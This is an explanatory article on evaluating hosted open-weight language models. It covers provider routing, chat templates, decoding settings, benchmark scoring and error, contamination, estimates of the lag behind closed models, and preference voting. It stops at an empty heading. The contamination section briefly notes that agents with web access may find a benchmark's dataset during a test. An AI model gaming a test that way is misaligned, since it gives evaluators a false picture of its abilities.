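# Evaluating Instruction-Tuned Open-Weight Language Models Through Hosted Services

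## Open weights, instruction tuning and hosted services

An open-weight language model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the learned numbers that define it. Examples include Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The OECD found that more than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) offered commercially in spring 2025 had open weights. Most people who use these models don't download them, but send their questions over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. The answers depend on the provider's software, settings and filters as well as the weights, so testing a model this way tests all of them together.

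### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. In the basic version of this procedure, generating an answer of five hundred tokens requires running the model five hundred times.

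Developers first train the weights to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, a base model, continued with similar requests, such as to explain gravity or evolution to a six-year-old. This is a plausible continuation, since the prompt could easily come from a list of exercises. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, produced an explanation about people going to the moon.

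That further training is instruction tuning. OpenAI hired people to write model answers to its customers' prompts and trained GPT-3 on those answers. The same workers then ranked competing outputs, a separate model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI used its predictions as the reward in a last round of training. The workers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, and OpenAI interpreted it as having "unlocked" abilities that the model already had but that were hard to reach by prompting.

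Tuning on customers' tasks alone also made the model worse at some academic tests, which OpenAI countered by mixing some of the original training text back in. A base model and its tuned version therefore have different weights and different test results, and a score for one does not apply to the other. GPT-3 and InstructGPT never had open weights, and methods have changed since 2022, but the names of open models still reflect this distinction. For example, the tuned version of Kimi K2 is called Kimi-K2-Instruct.

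### Why people pay to use free weights

Developers use hosted services to run open-weight models mostly because of the hardware required. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights, of which roughly 32 billion are used to compute each token, according to the *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* page from vLLM, an open-source inference engine (software that runs models). All trillion still have to be held in memory. Moonshot publishes them in an 8-bit format called FP8, so they take up about a terabyte, and an Nvidia H800 GPU holds 80 gigabytes. The smallest deployment with the full context of 128,000 tokens takes 16 such GPUs, according to vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide*, which draws on Moonshot's own guidance. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the same requirement to explain why developers turn to outside providers.

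Better GPUs have not removed the problem, because the models have grown too. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes it as barely fitting on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, and on the slightly older B200 it needs at least 16. Hardware on that scale pays for itself only if it stays busy, which a provider can achieve by serving many customers at once. Many small models, however, run on a single GPU or a laptop.

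The 8-bit format is a form of quantisation, which means storing or computing with weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and time. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory. Providers often quantise further than the developer did, which can change the output. But a low bit count on a provider's price list is little evidence of this by itself. Kimi K3's official weights already use a 4-bit format for most of the model, so a 4-bit K3 endpoint may be running exactly what Moonshot published, while a 4-bit K2 endpoint is not.

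### The path of one request

Suppose a travel app runs on Kimi K2 Instruct and lets the model query a weather service. A user asks the app whether it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow.

The app may send the question to a router, a service that passes each request to one of several providers of the same model. By default, according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* guide, the router gives each provider a share of the traffic based on price, speed, failure rate and a few other measures, then picks one at random for each request in proportion to those shares. Later messages in a conversation stay with the same provider while its cache of the earlier ones lasts, but two people who send the same question in the same minute may get answers from different companies. A provider can also run several endpoints, or separate services, for the same model, so the provider's name may not identify which one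 answered. DeepInfra, for instance, offers Google's Gemma 4 31B through both an 8-bit endpoint and a "turbo" one. Customers can pin a single endpoint and forbid substitutes, and testers should do so. An endpoint's numerical precision is harder to determine, because the precision levels customers can filter by on OpenRouter include "unknown".

Customers of a hosted service have only the model's name to tell them which model they are using. Wu and colleagues point out that no cryptographic proof backs this name, and that the client sees only the returned text and metadata that the provider controls. The provider could serve an older version of the model, or a cheaper one, under the same name.

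The system prompt is a block of standing instructions placed before the user's question. The travel app's system prompt might ask for short answers in metric units. The person asking about Lisbon does not normally see it, and the developer who wrote it cannot see whether the provider has altered it or added to it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, list altered prompts among the changes providers may make while the model's name stays the same.

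All of this has to be converted into one sequence of tokens, the only input the model accepts. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide stresses that a model tuned for conversation still only continues a sequence. The chat template is the rule for the conversion. It puts special tokens around each message to mark where it begins and ends and whether it came from the system prompt, the user or the model. For many models, it also adds a final marker that opens the model's reply. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying, as in the moon-landing example. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they come from the same base model, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers would make either perform drastically worse.

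Templates can be elaborate. Kimi K3's is a Python program that builds the token sequence directly, and vLLM needed its own version that treats anything a user types as ordinary text, even if it looks like a marker. Customers see none of this by default. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* can return the exact text the template produced on request, but a provider that uses vLLM can choose not to offer this option.

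The sequence then goes to the inference engine, which, besides setting the precision of the arithmetic, uses several optimizations for speed that the customer can't see. For Kimi K3, vLLM can use a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead and have the large model check the guesses in one pass, which raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. It can also process the prompt on one group of GPUs and generate the answer on another, but it must then copy the model's intermediate state across intact, with no stale data from earlier requests left in the gaps. In principle, none of this should make the answers worse, but whether it does in practice has to be tested.

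The engine computes a probability for each possible next token, and the decoding settings determine how it picks one. The best-known setting is temperature. The engine divides each token's raw score z by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities, so each probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes the output more predictable. At 0, by convention, the engine always picks the most likely token. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. With a top-p of 0.9, the engine keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In this example, it keeps the first two and never picks the third. Some endpoints also report the logarithms of the probabilities, called log probabilities,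 which are very useful to testers, but many endpoints do not.

A customer who doesn't choose settings such as temperature gets the defaults, and cannot tell who chose them. vLLM takes them from a file that the developer publishes with the weights, unless the provider turns this off when starting the server. Settings that the customer does choose may not be applied either. By default, OpenRouter may send a request to a provider that does not support all of its settings, and that provider ignores the ones it does not recognise, so a published test "at temperature 0" may have run at another temperature without the tester knowing.

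An endpoint's output cap is the maximum number of tokens the model can produce in one response, and a model that reasons at length can reach it before answering. Providers also have a reason to shorten the context, the total amount of text the model can work with, because a long context uses more memory. Kimi K2 can handle 131,072 tokens, but according to vLLM's guidance, half of that is enough for most purposes.

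Before returning the model's text, the provider or the app may pass it through a filter, a separate program that blocks or replaces certain content. OpenAI offered such filters alongside InstructGPT. An outside evaluator often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

The last program on the path is the parser. The model's raw output is a single sequence of tokens, with special markers between the reasoning, the answer and any tool calls. A tool call is structured output that requests an action from outside software, in this case fetching tomorrow's forecast for Lisbon. The parser splits the sequence into labelled fields, the app fetches the forecast and sends it back, and the process repeats with a longer conversation. For Kimi K2, the provider has to turn on the tool-call parser when it starts the server, and the customer can only check whether it did by trying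 a tool call.

Services also use different field names for a model's reasoning. According to *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a comparison on Mozilla.ai's blog, vLLM returns it in "reasoning_content", Ollama in "thinking" and Groq in "reasoning". A test script that reads the wrong field will record that the model did no reasoning. Li and colleagues also found endpoints that reported success but returned an empty response when something had failed, which makes a fault in the service look the same as an empty answer from the model.

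### One name, many services

Li and colleagues conclude that a model's name is too vague to describe what a customer buys. They define a hosted service by eight things together:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the model variant, p the provider, π the protocol (the format for requests and responses), W the context limit, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. A change in any one of them makes it a different service. Because t is included, a measurement from October describes the service only as it was in October. Unlike price or speed, the context limit has a strict minimum for each task, and an endpoint that falls below it is useless for that task however cheap it is.

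This definition has no separate symbols for numerical precision, decoding defaults or filters. Li and colleagues recognize that providers can change these, and do not claim that endpoints with the same model name ran identical weights. Wu and colleagues, who aim to check what a provider advertises, instead list model family, version, precision, decoding and serving settings, and interface behaviour, such as the format of tool calls. Their list is probably more useful for evaluators, as long as they add the provider and the date.

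The market figures in Li and colleagues' study cover the last quarter of 2025. Of the 29 providers they observed, 23 served DeepSeek-V3.1. Five of the 16 model families shown received 87.4% of the requests, and users kept requesting older versions after newer ones came out. Most list prices for popular models were within 5% of the official price. Speed and reliability varied far more. Some providers had slow responses in fewer than 0.3% of calls and others in nearly 5%. For about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, choosing among providers cost 37.8% less than paying the official price.

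These data come from AI Ping, a routing service run by QingCheng.AI. Several of the researchers work at the company, which they declare as a possible conflict of interest. They describe the data as a sample of their own service's traffic rather than a census, and about nine in ten requests came from inside China, according to the locations in the logs. These limitations do little to weaken the count of providers, at least as a description of one large catalogue. The saving on Qwen3-32B deserves more caution, because the result helps sell the kind of service AI Ping offers and the comparison did not check whether the cheaper answers were as good.

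### Three questions to keep apart

Almost any step along this path can cause a poor test score from an endpoint, so it matters which question the tester wanted to answer.

Testers get the best evidence of what the weights can do by running the official files themselves in a known setup, with the right template and enough room for long answers. This copy can also serve as a reference deployment against which to compare an endpoint. Its score is still closer to a lower bound on ability than to a measure of it, since a better prompt or different settings might have raised the score.

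Testing an endpoint evaluates one provider's service at one time. The natural test is to send the same prompts with the same settings to the endpoint and to the reference deployment, then compare the outputs. A clear difference is evidence that the endpoint departs from what the provider advertises. Wu and colleagues caution that the text alone cannot prove which component changed or whether the change was deliberate.

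A finished product, such as the travel app, adds a system prompt, tools and filters to the model. OpenAI wrote of its own models in 2022 that safety depends on how a company deploys a model as well as on how the model behaves. A product may block requests that the weights alone would fulfil, so testing only the weights can make the product look more dangerous than it is. Someone who downloads the same open weights gets none of the product's filters, so a clean result for the product doesn't show that the weights will be safe elsewhere.

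## Benchmarks with checkable answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each answer is right. GPQA Diamond, one of the most widely used, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. PhD-level specialists wrote them, and the set includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A developer announcing a new model may report a single score on this test, such as 77%, but that score depends on choices made by whoever ran the test.

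### From a question to a score

The tester first wraps each question in a prompt. The research group Epoch AI compared four public testing programs and found that each did this differently. EleutherAI's program includes an instruction to think step by step and by default runs hosted models at temperature 0. OpenAI's simple-evals includes that instruction too, adds one to end with a line that reads "Answer:" followed by a letter, and uses temperature 0.5. Groq's openbench uses the same last-line instruction and temperature, but omits the step-by-step instruction and always adds a system prompt. The program OpenAI published with gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, includes only an instruction to give the final answer as a letter, and uses temperature 1.

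The model then generates its reasoning and answer. According to Epoch, gpt-oss-120b needs an output cap above 32,000 tokens to do GPQA Diamond properly.

Next, a program extracts the letter from the text, usually by searching for a fixed pattern. If the pattern is "Answer: C" and the model writes "the correct option is (C)", a program that accepts only that pattern finds no match and records a wrong answer. Grading multiple choice is trivial once the letter is extracted, since the program only compares two letters.

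The tester usually repeats the whole test and averages the results. With n questions and K runs, let x(i,k) be 1 if the model got question i right in run k, and 0 otherwise. The score is then

score = (1 / nK) × Σᵢ Σₖ x(i,k)

Epoch puts the usual number of runs for a test like GPQA Diamond at between 8 and 32.

### Scoring probabilities instead of text

There is an older method that needs no generated answer. The tester gives the model the question followed by one of the options, and adds up the log probabilities of the option's tokens:

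log P(option | question) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens of the option)

After doing this for every option, the tester counts the one with the highest total as the model's answer. This method suits base models because they don't have to produce an answer. It also takes little compute and requires no random sampling or answer extraction.

The method also involves arbitrary choices, such as whether to adjust for an option's length. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.2, and another is three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. Their total log-probabilities are −1.61 and −2.08, so the short option scores higher. If the tester divides each total by the number of tokens, the long option scores higher, with −0.69 against −1.61. Many testers avoid this problem by labeling the options A to D and comparing only the probabilities of the four letters.

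Chat endpoints usually rule this method out because it requires log probabilities for text that the tester chose. Endpoints that return log probabilities typically do so only for tokens the model generated and a few close alternatives. The provider's chat template also starts a new reply, so the tester often can't insert an option there and measure its probability. Even with full access, the tester would learn little from the letter probabilities at the start of the reply if the model reasons for thousands of tokens before it chooses.

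Testers of hosted instruction-tuned models almost always score generated text, which is also what users receive. A probability-based score for the same weights measures something else, so a difference between the two scores is not evidence that the endpoint is faulty.

### What the main benchmarks contain

IFEval, which Google researchers published in 2023, tests whether a model follows instructions. It has about 500 prompts with constraints that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using no commas. A response can meet every constraint and still be poor. By early 2025, strong models scored above 90%. IFBench, which the Allen Institute for AI published that year, has 58 new kinds of constraint. It tests whether models have learned to follow instructions in general or only the kinds in IFEval.

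AIME 2025 is a competition for American high-school students, with 30 problems over two papers. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so grading is easy and guessing rarely works. Some evaluators use a mock version, OTIS Mock AIME, with the same format. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 questions by specialists in many fields. Some are multiple choice, but most have a short exact answer, and a second language model judges whether the response matches it.

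Two common benchmarks test tool use. In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the model receives a request and a list of available functions. For the question about rain in Lisbon, it would have to call the weather function with the right city and date. The grader compares the function name and arguments with the accepted ones, and in longer tasks it also checks the final state of a simulated system. In TAU-bench, the model works as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline, and another language model plays the customer. The grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. Epoch warns that the choice of customer model can noticeably change the score.

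SWE-bench gives the model a code repository and a report of a real bug from GitHub, then grades the repair by running the project's tests. Most testers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people have screened, but they don't always run all of it. OpenAI ran only 477 of the problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, such as compiling a program or configuring a server, and its tests check the state of the machine after the model has finished.

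Some benchmarks with checkable answers no longer separate the strongest models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published comparable results for five models in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). Only two of the five, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, have open weights. The scores are percentages with their standard errors.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
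|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME 2025 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

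Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are tied on GPQA Diamond but 17 points apart on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. The mock AIME does not help rank these models. SWE-bench Verified still separated closed models from open ones in July, but the top two were only 2.5 points apart, and stronger models have come out since.

Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues also complain that leaderboards disagree and separate the top models poorly. Maintainers of composite indexes respond by replacing the tests. The current version of one of the best-known indexes, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general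 knowledge. It leaves models much more room to score higher. Raschka's public gallery of models lists Mistral Large 4 with 13 out of 100 in science and 26 overall.

### The error in a score

Suppose a model scores 77% in one run of GPQA Diamond. If p is the score and n the number of questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval is about twice as wide on each side, plus or minus 6 points, so it runs from 71% to 83%.

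Epoch saw a spread of this size when it ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch concluded that the differences were not statistically significant with so few questions. The interval above is slightly too wide for this comparison because every setting was tested on the same 198 questions, so an easy or hard selection would have affected them all. Epoch also reported, more convincingly, that scores varied within about the same range even when nothing in the set-up changed. The experiment therefore found no effect of prompt or temperature, but it could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

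Repeats help with only part of this error. Imagine a model that always gets 65% of the questions right, always gets 11% wrong, and has an even chance on the other 24%. Its expected score is 77%. Over K runs, its standard error is

√((B + W/K) / n)

where B is the variance in difficulty between questions (0.117 here) and W is the average variance within a question (0.06). One run gives a standard error of 3.0 points, 16 runs give 2.5, and no number of runs can bring it below 2.4. Only more questions would do that.

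Repeated runs are much more useful for testing whether two endpoints perform equally well on the same questions, because the variance between questions mostly cancels out. In this example, scores from single runs on the same questions have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and averages of 16 runs have a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

Repeating a test does not fix errors that recur in every run, such as a wrong answer key, a faulty extraction pattern or an output cap that is too low. At temperature 0, repeated runs also tend to give nearly the same answers, so they add little information. CAISI's 98.6% for GLM-5.2 on the mock AIME must be an average over repeated runs, since one run of 30 problems can give 96.7% or 100% but nothing in between. The score's small standard error does not mean the model would do as well on 30 harder problems.

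### Sensitivity to the prompt and the scaffold

Prompts can still affect scores, despite Epoch's result for gpt-oss. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, which requests an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, a larger difference than the gaps between models on those tests. CAISI does not explain the difference. The prompt may have improved the model's reasoning, or it may have made the final answer easier for the grader to find by putting it on its own line.

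Benchmarks that involve many steps are even more sensitive. They need a scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch found that changing the scaffold alone shifted the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch considers weaker models the most affected. The request format can also affect scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface instead of the common chat format. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on TAU-bench between its own interface and that format. Both companies are describing their own products, but their figures are a good reason to record the protocol along with the score. Scores also differ by provider, even when the tester changes nothing else.

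Published tables often mix results from different set-ups. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the team that runs the private coding benchmark WeirdML, checked where the scores on 17 benchmarks came from. Epoch ran every model itself on GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME. On GSM8K, an older set of school maths problems, about 70% of the scores came from the developers' own reports. Terminal-Bench accepted submissions with different scaffolds. On Humanity's Last Exam, every record-setting open-model score in the analysis was self-reported.

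### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model has trained on its questions or on close copies of them. The AIME 2025 problems and solutions have been online since February 2025, so any model trained after that may have seen them. Developers can also raise a model's score without any leaked questions by training it on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Agents with web access may find the dataset during the test, even if they weren't trained on it. Epoch notes that evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites to prevent this.

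The WeirdML team's analysis gives some indirect evidence of how much this matters. For each benchmark, the team set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the delay between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models trailed by about 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions are not available for download. The team infers that developers of open models have failed to filter out all benchmark data, have trained towards the tests, or both.

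That is a plausible reading, but the public and private sets contain different tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of contamination. For example, all three "reasoning" benchmarks are private, and open models may simply be weaker at reasoning. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems, which could raise the scores of closed models and exaggerate the gap. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about which data points to accept, and the team overruled some of them.

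Hosted services make it harder to keep a test private, since the tester has to send the questions to the provider. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its test set "semi-private" because nobody can download it, but commercial services receive the questions during each evaluation. Epoch, the WeirdML team and the evaluator METR protect their questions by running open Chinese models through outside providers that promise not to keep data. Those providers may run the models slightly worse than their developers do, which could explain part of the larger gap on private benchmarks. Testers can avoid both problems by running the weights on their own machines, but few can afford to do this for the largest models.

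### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between open-weight and proprietary models is easier to interpret as a lag in time than as a difference in points, and several people have tried to measure that lag. The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3. For each major open-weight model, Raschka took its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and looked for the first public proprietary model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

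The leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. At release, the lag behind proprietary models was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag has grown to 93 days only because 29 days have passed since its release.

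These numbers are less exact than they look. Each lag is measured from the release date of a proprietary model, so a small change in score can make it jump. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 323 instead of 337, its lag at release would have been 148 days, more than twice as long. Raschka points out that the method also leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

Epoch AI arrived at a similar figure with its own index, which combines dozens of benchmarks and rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. A 77% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, becomes (0.77 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 69%. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Individual scores are uncertain here too. Kimi K2.6 scored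 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's interval from 155.4 to 165.8. Some of the open models ran on outside providers such as Fireworks and Together, so their results include the effects of any changes those providers made.

The gap may be wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

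### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most disputed estimate comes from CAISI (2026), which reported on May 1 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a week old, trailed the frontier by about eight months and performed about as well as GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, it used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

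pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain. It then converted ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, these scores imply a chance of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

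CAISI itself ran the weights of DeepSeek's model on cloud GPUs with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. According to the July report, whose table repeats the DeepSeek scores, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and did not query DeepSeek's service or any outside provider. The evaluation is therefore evidence about the weights, and a bad provider cannot explain the result. CAISI warns that tests of hosted versions may give different results.

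Brand and Lambert (2026) made the main critique in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models. They trace the large gap to three benchmarks, and CAISI's table supports them. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond (a set of hacking challenges), 34 behind on PortBench and 33 behind on ARC-AGI-2 (a test of abstract reasoning). It was never more than 7 points behind on the other six. Domains had equal weight, and CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only cybersecurity benchmark and ARC-AGI-2 the only one for abstract reasoning, so each counted far more than any of the three mathematics benchmarks. CAISI had also run only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest with the same statistical method.

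This doesn't make the gap an artefact, because the mathematics tests were too easy to reveal a difference between these models, and a fair evaluation should give more weight to tests that can. But the eight-month figure depends heavily on which hard tests CAISI included, and the margin of error for DeepSeek's score, plus or minus 28 points, does not cover that choice. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a statistical concern as well in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They simulated 18,000 conditions and found that some estimation tools rank models unreliably when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly distributed. CAISI had 35 models, which is few by the standards of human testing, though it used the simplest form of item response theory.

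Brand and Lambert also object to the scaffold. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent and a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work in fuller products such as Claude Code. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for such reasons. Using the same scaffold for every model is fair in one sense, but it would exaggerate the gap between stronger and weaker models if the weaker ones lose more from a poor scaffold, as Epoch found. Brand wrote most of the critique, and Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

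The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap between American and Chinese models widening, but the article pointed out that the gap had stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index. Others accepted CAISI's general conclusion, including McGuire, who judged in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the model was not competitive with American frontier models.

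CAISI does not appear to have answered its critics directly. In its original report, however, it said it had committed to the benchmarks in advance, which makes it less likely that it picked those on which DeepSeek did badly. It also stressed that two of the tests, PortBench and the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, were uncontaminated. Contamination may not explain DeepSeek's better results on public tests, because CAISI's own table shows a similar drop for a closed model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified and 44% on PortBench, while GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored 73% and 41%. PortBench may simply be harder for weaker models in general.

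By July, CAISI estimated a shorter lag for the best open-weight model. It placed GLM-5.2, released in June, level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI still used the simple agent, but its table of capability results no longer included ARC-AGI-2. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated a lag of only 3.4 months for the same model, using the then-current version of the Artificial Analysis index.

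## Human preference votes and AI judges

Many requests have no single right answer that a program could check. If someone asks the travel app to plan three days in Lisbon with small children, very different plans might all be good. Evaluators therefore hire people to judge the responses, invite the public to vote, or use another language model as the judge.

Evaluators usually ask people which of two answers is better, because people find that easier than deciding whether one answer deserves a 6 or a 7. The votes show how one model compares with another for those judges and prompts, but they don't establish that either answer is true.

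### Paid raters

Companies also collect preference votes from paid raters, as Meta did in studies of its early Llama chat models. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected about 4,000 prompts, some single questions and some longer conversations. Three raters compared each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, judging which was more helpful while also being safe and honest. The largest Llama 2 chat model beat the March 2023 version of ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and tied in 31.5%, so the two were about level.

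The raters often disagreed. Meta used Gwet's AC2 to measure their agreement, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and were lower when the two models were closely matched, as Llama 2 and ChatGPT were. Meta also acknowledged that the prompt set included no coding or reasoning tasks, that raters judged only the last answer in each conversation, and that other prompts or instructions could have changed the result.

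Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024) addressed some of these problems in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. They used about 7,000 prompts, including some on coding, reasoning and three languages besides English, and withheld them from the teams that trained the models. Llama 3.1 405B scored about the same as an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and had mixed results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tone, structure and length strongly influenced the ratings, and Meta was optimising for all three in training.

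Paid studies have known prompts and written instructions, so another team could in principle repeat them. But in both of these studies, the company that made the model also chose the prompts and wrote the instructions. Meta generated Llama's answers itself, so the results apply to the weights in Meta's own set-up, not to any provider's endpoint.

### Public votes between anonymous models

The best-known public vote is Arena, which began at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena before taking its current name in early 2026. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings.

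A simple percentage of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If A wins two votes for every one it loses to B, and B does the same against C, the model predicts that A will win four for every one it loses to C, even if nobody has compared A with C. The software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This is a logistic regression, and Arena rescales the result only to make the numbers resemble chess ratings. On that scale, where R is a model's rating,

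P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A 50-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.125)), or about 57%. Ignoring ties, voters would still prefer the lower-ranked model about 43% of the time.

When two models are closely matched, one percentage point of the vote corresponds to about 7 rating points. A model with 4,000 votes should therefore have a 95% interval of about plus or minus 11 points, and Arena's table from mid-November 2026 gives plus or minus 10 for a model with 3,995. With intervals this wide, models a few places apart are often effectively tied.

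Voters also respond to presentation. Arena's correction for this adds a term to the regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, β is a model's strength after the correction, z is the differences in length and formatting between the two answers, and γ is the estimated effect of those differences on votes. When Arena first applied the correction in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell, while Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The correction helps, but if longer answers contain more useful information, it removes some of the quality along with the style.

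Arena has since found other biases. Since March 2026, it has turned some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression.

### Where open-weight models stand

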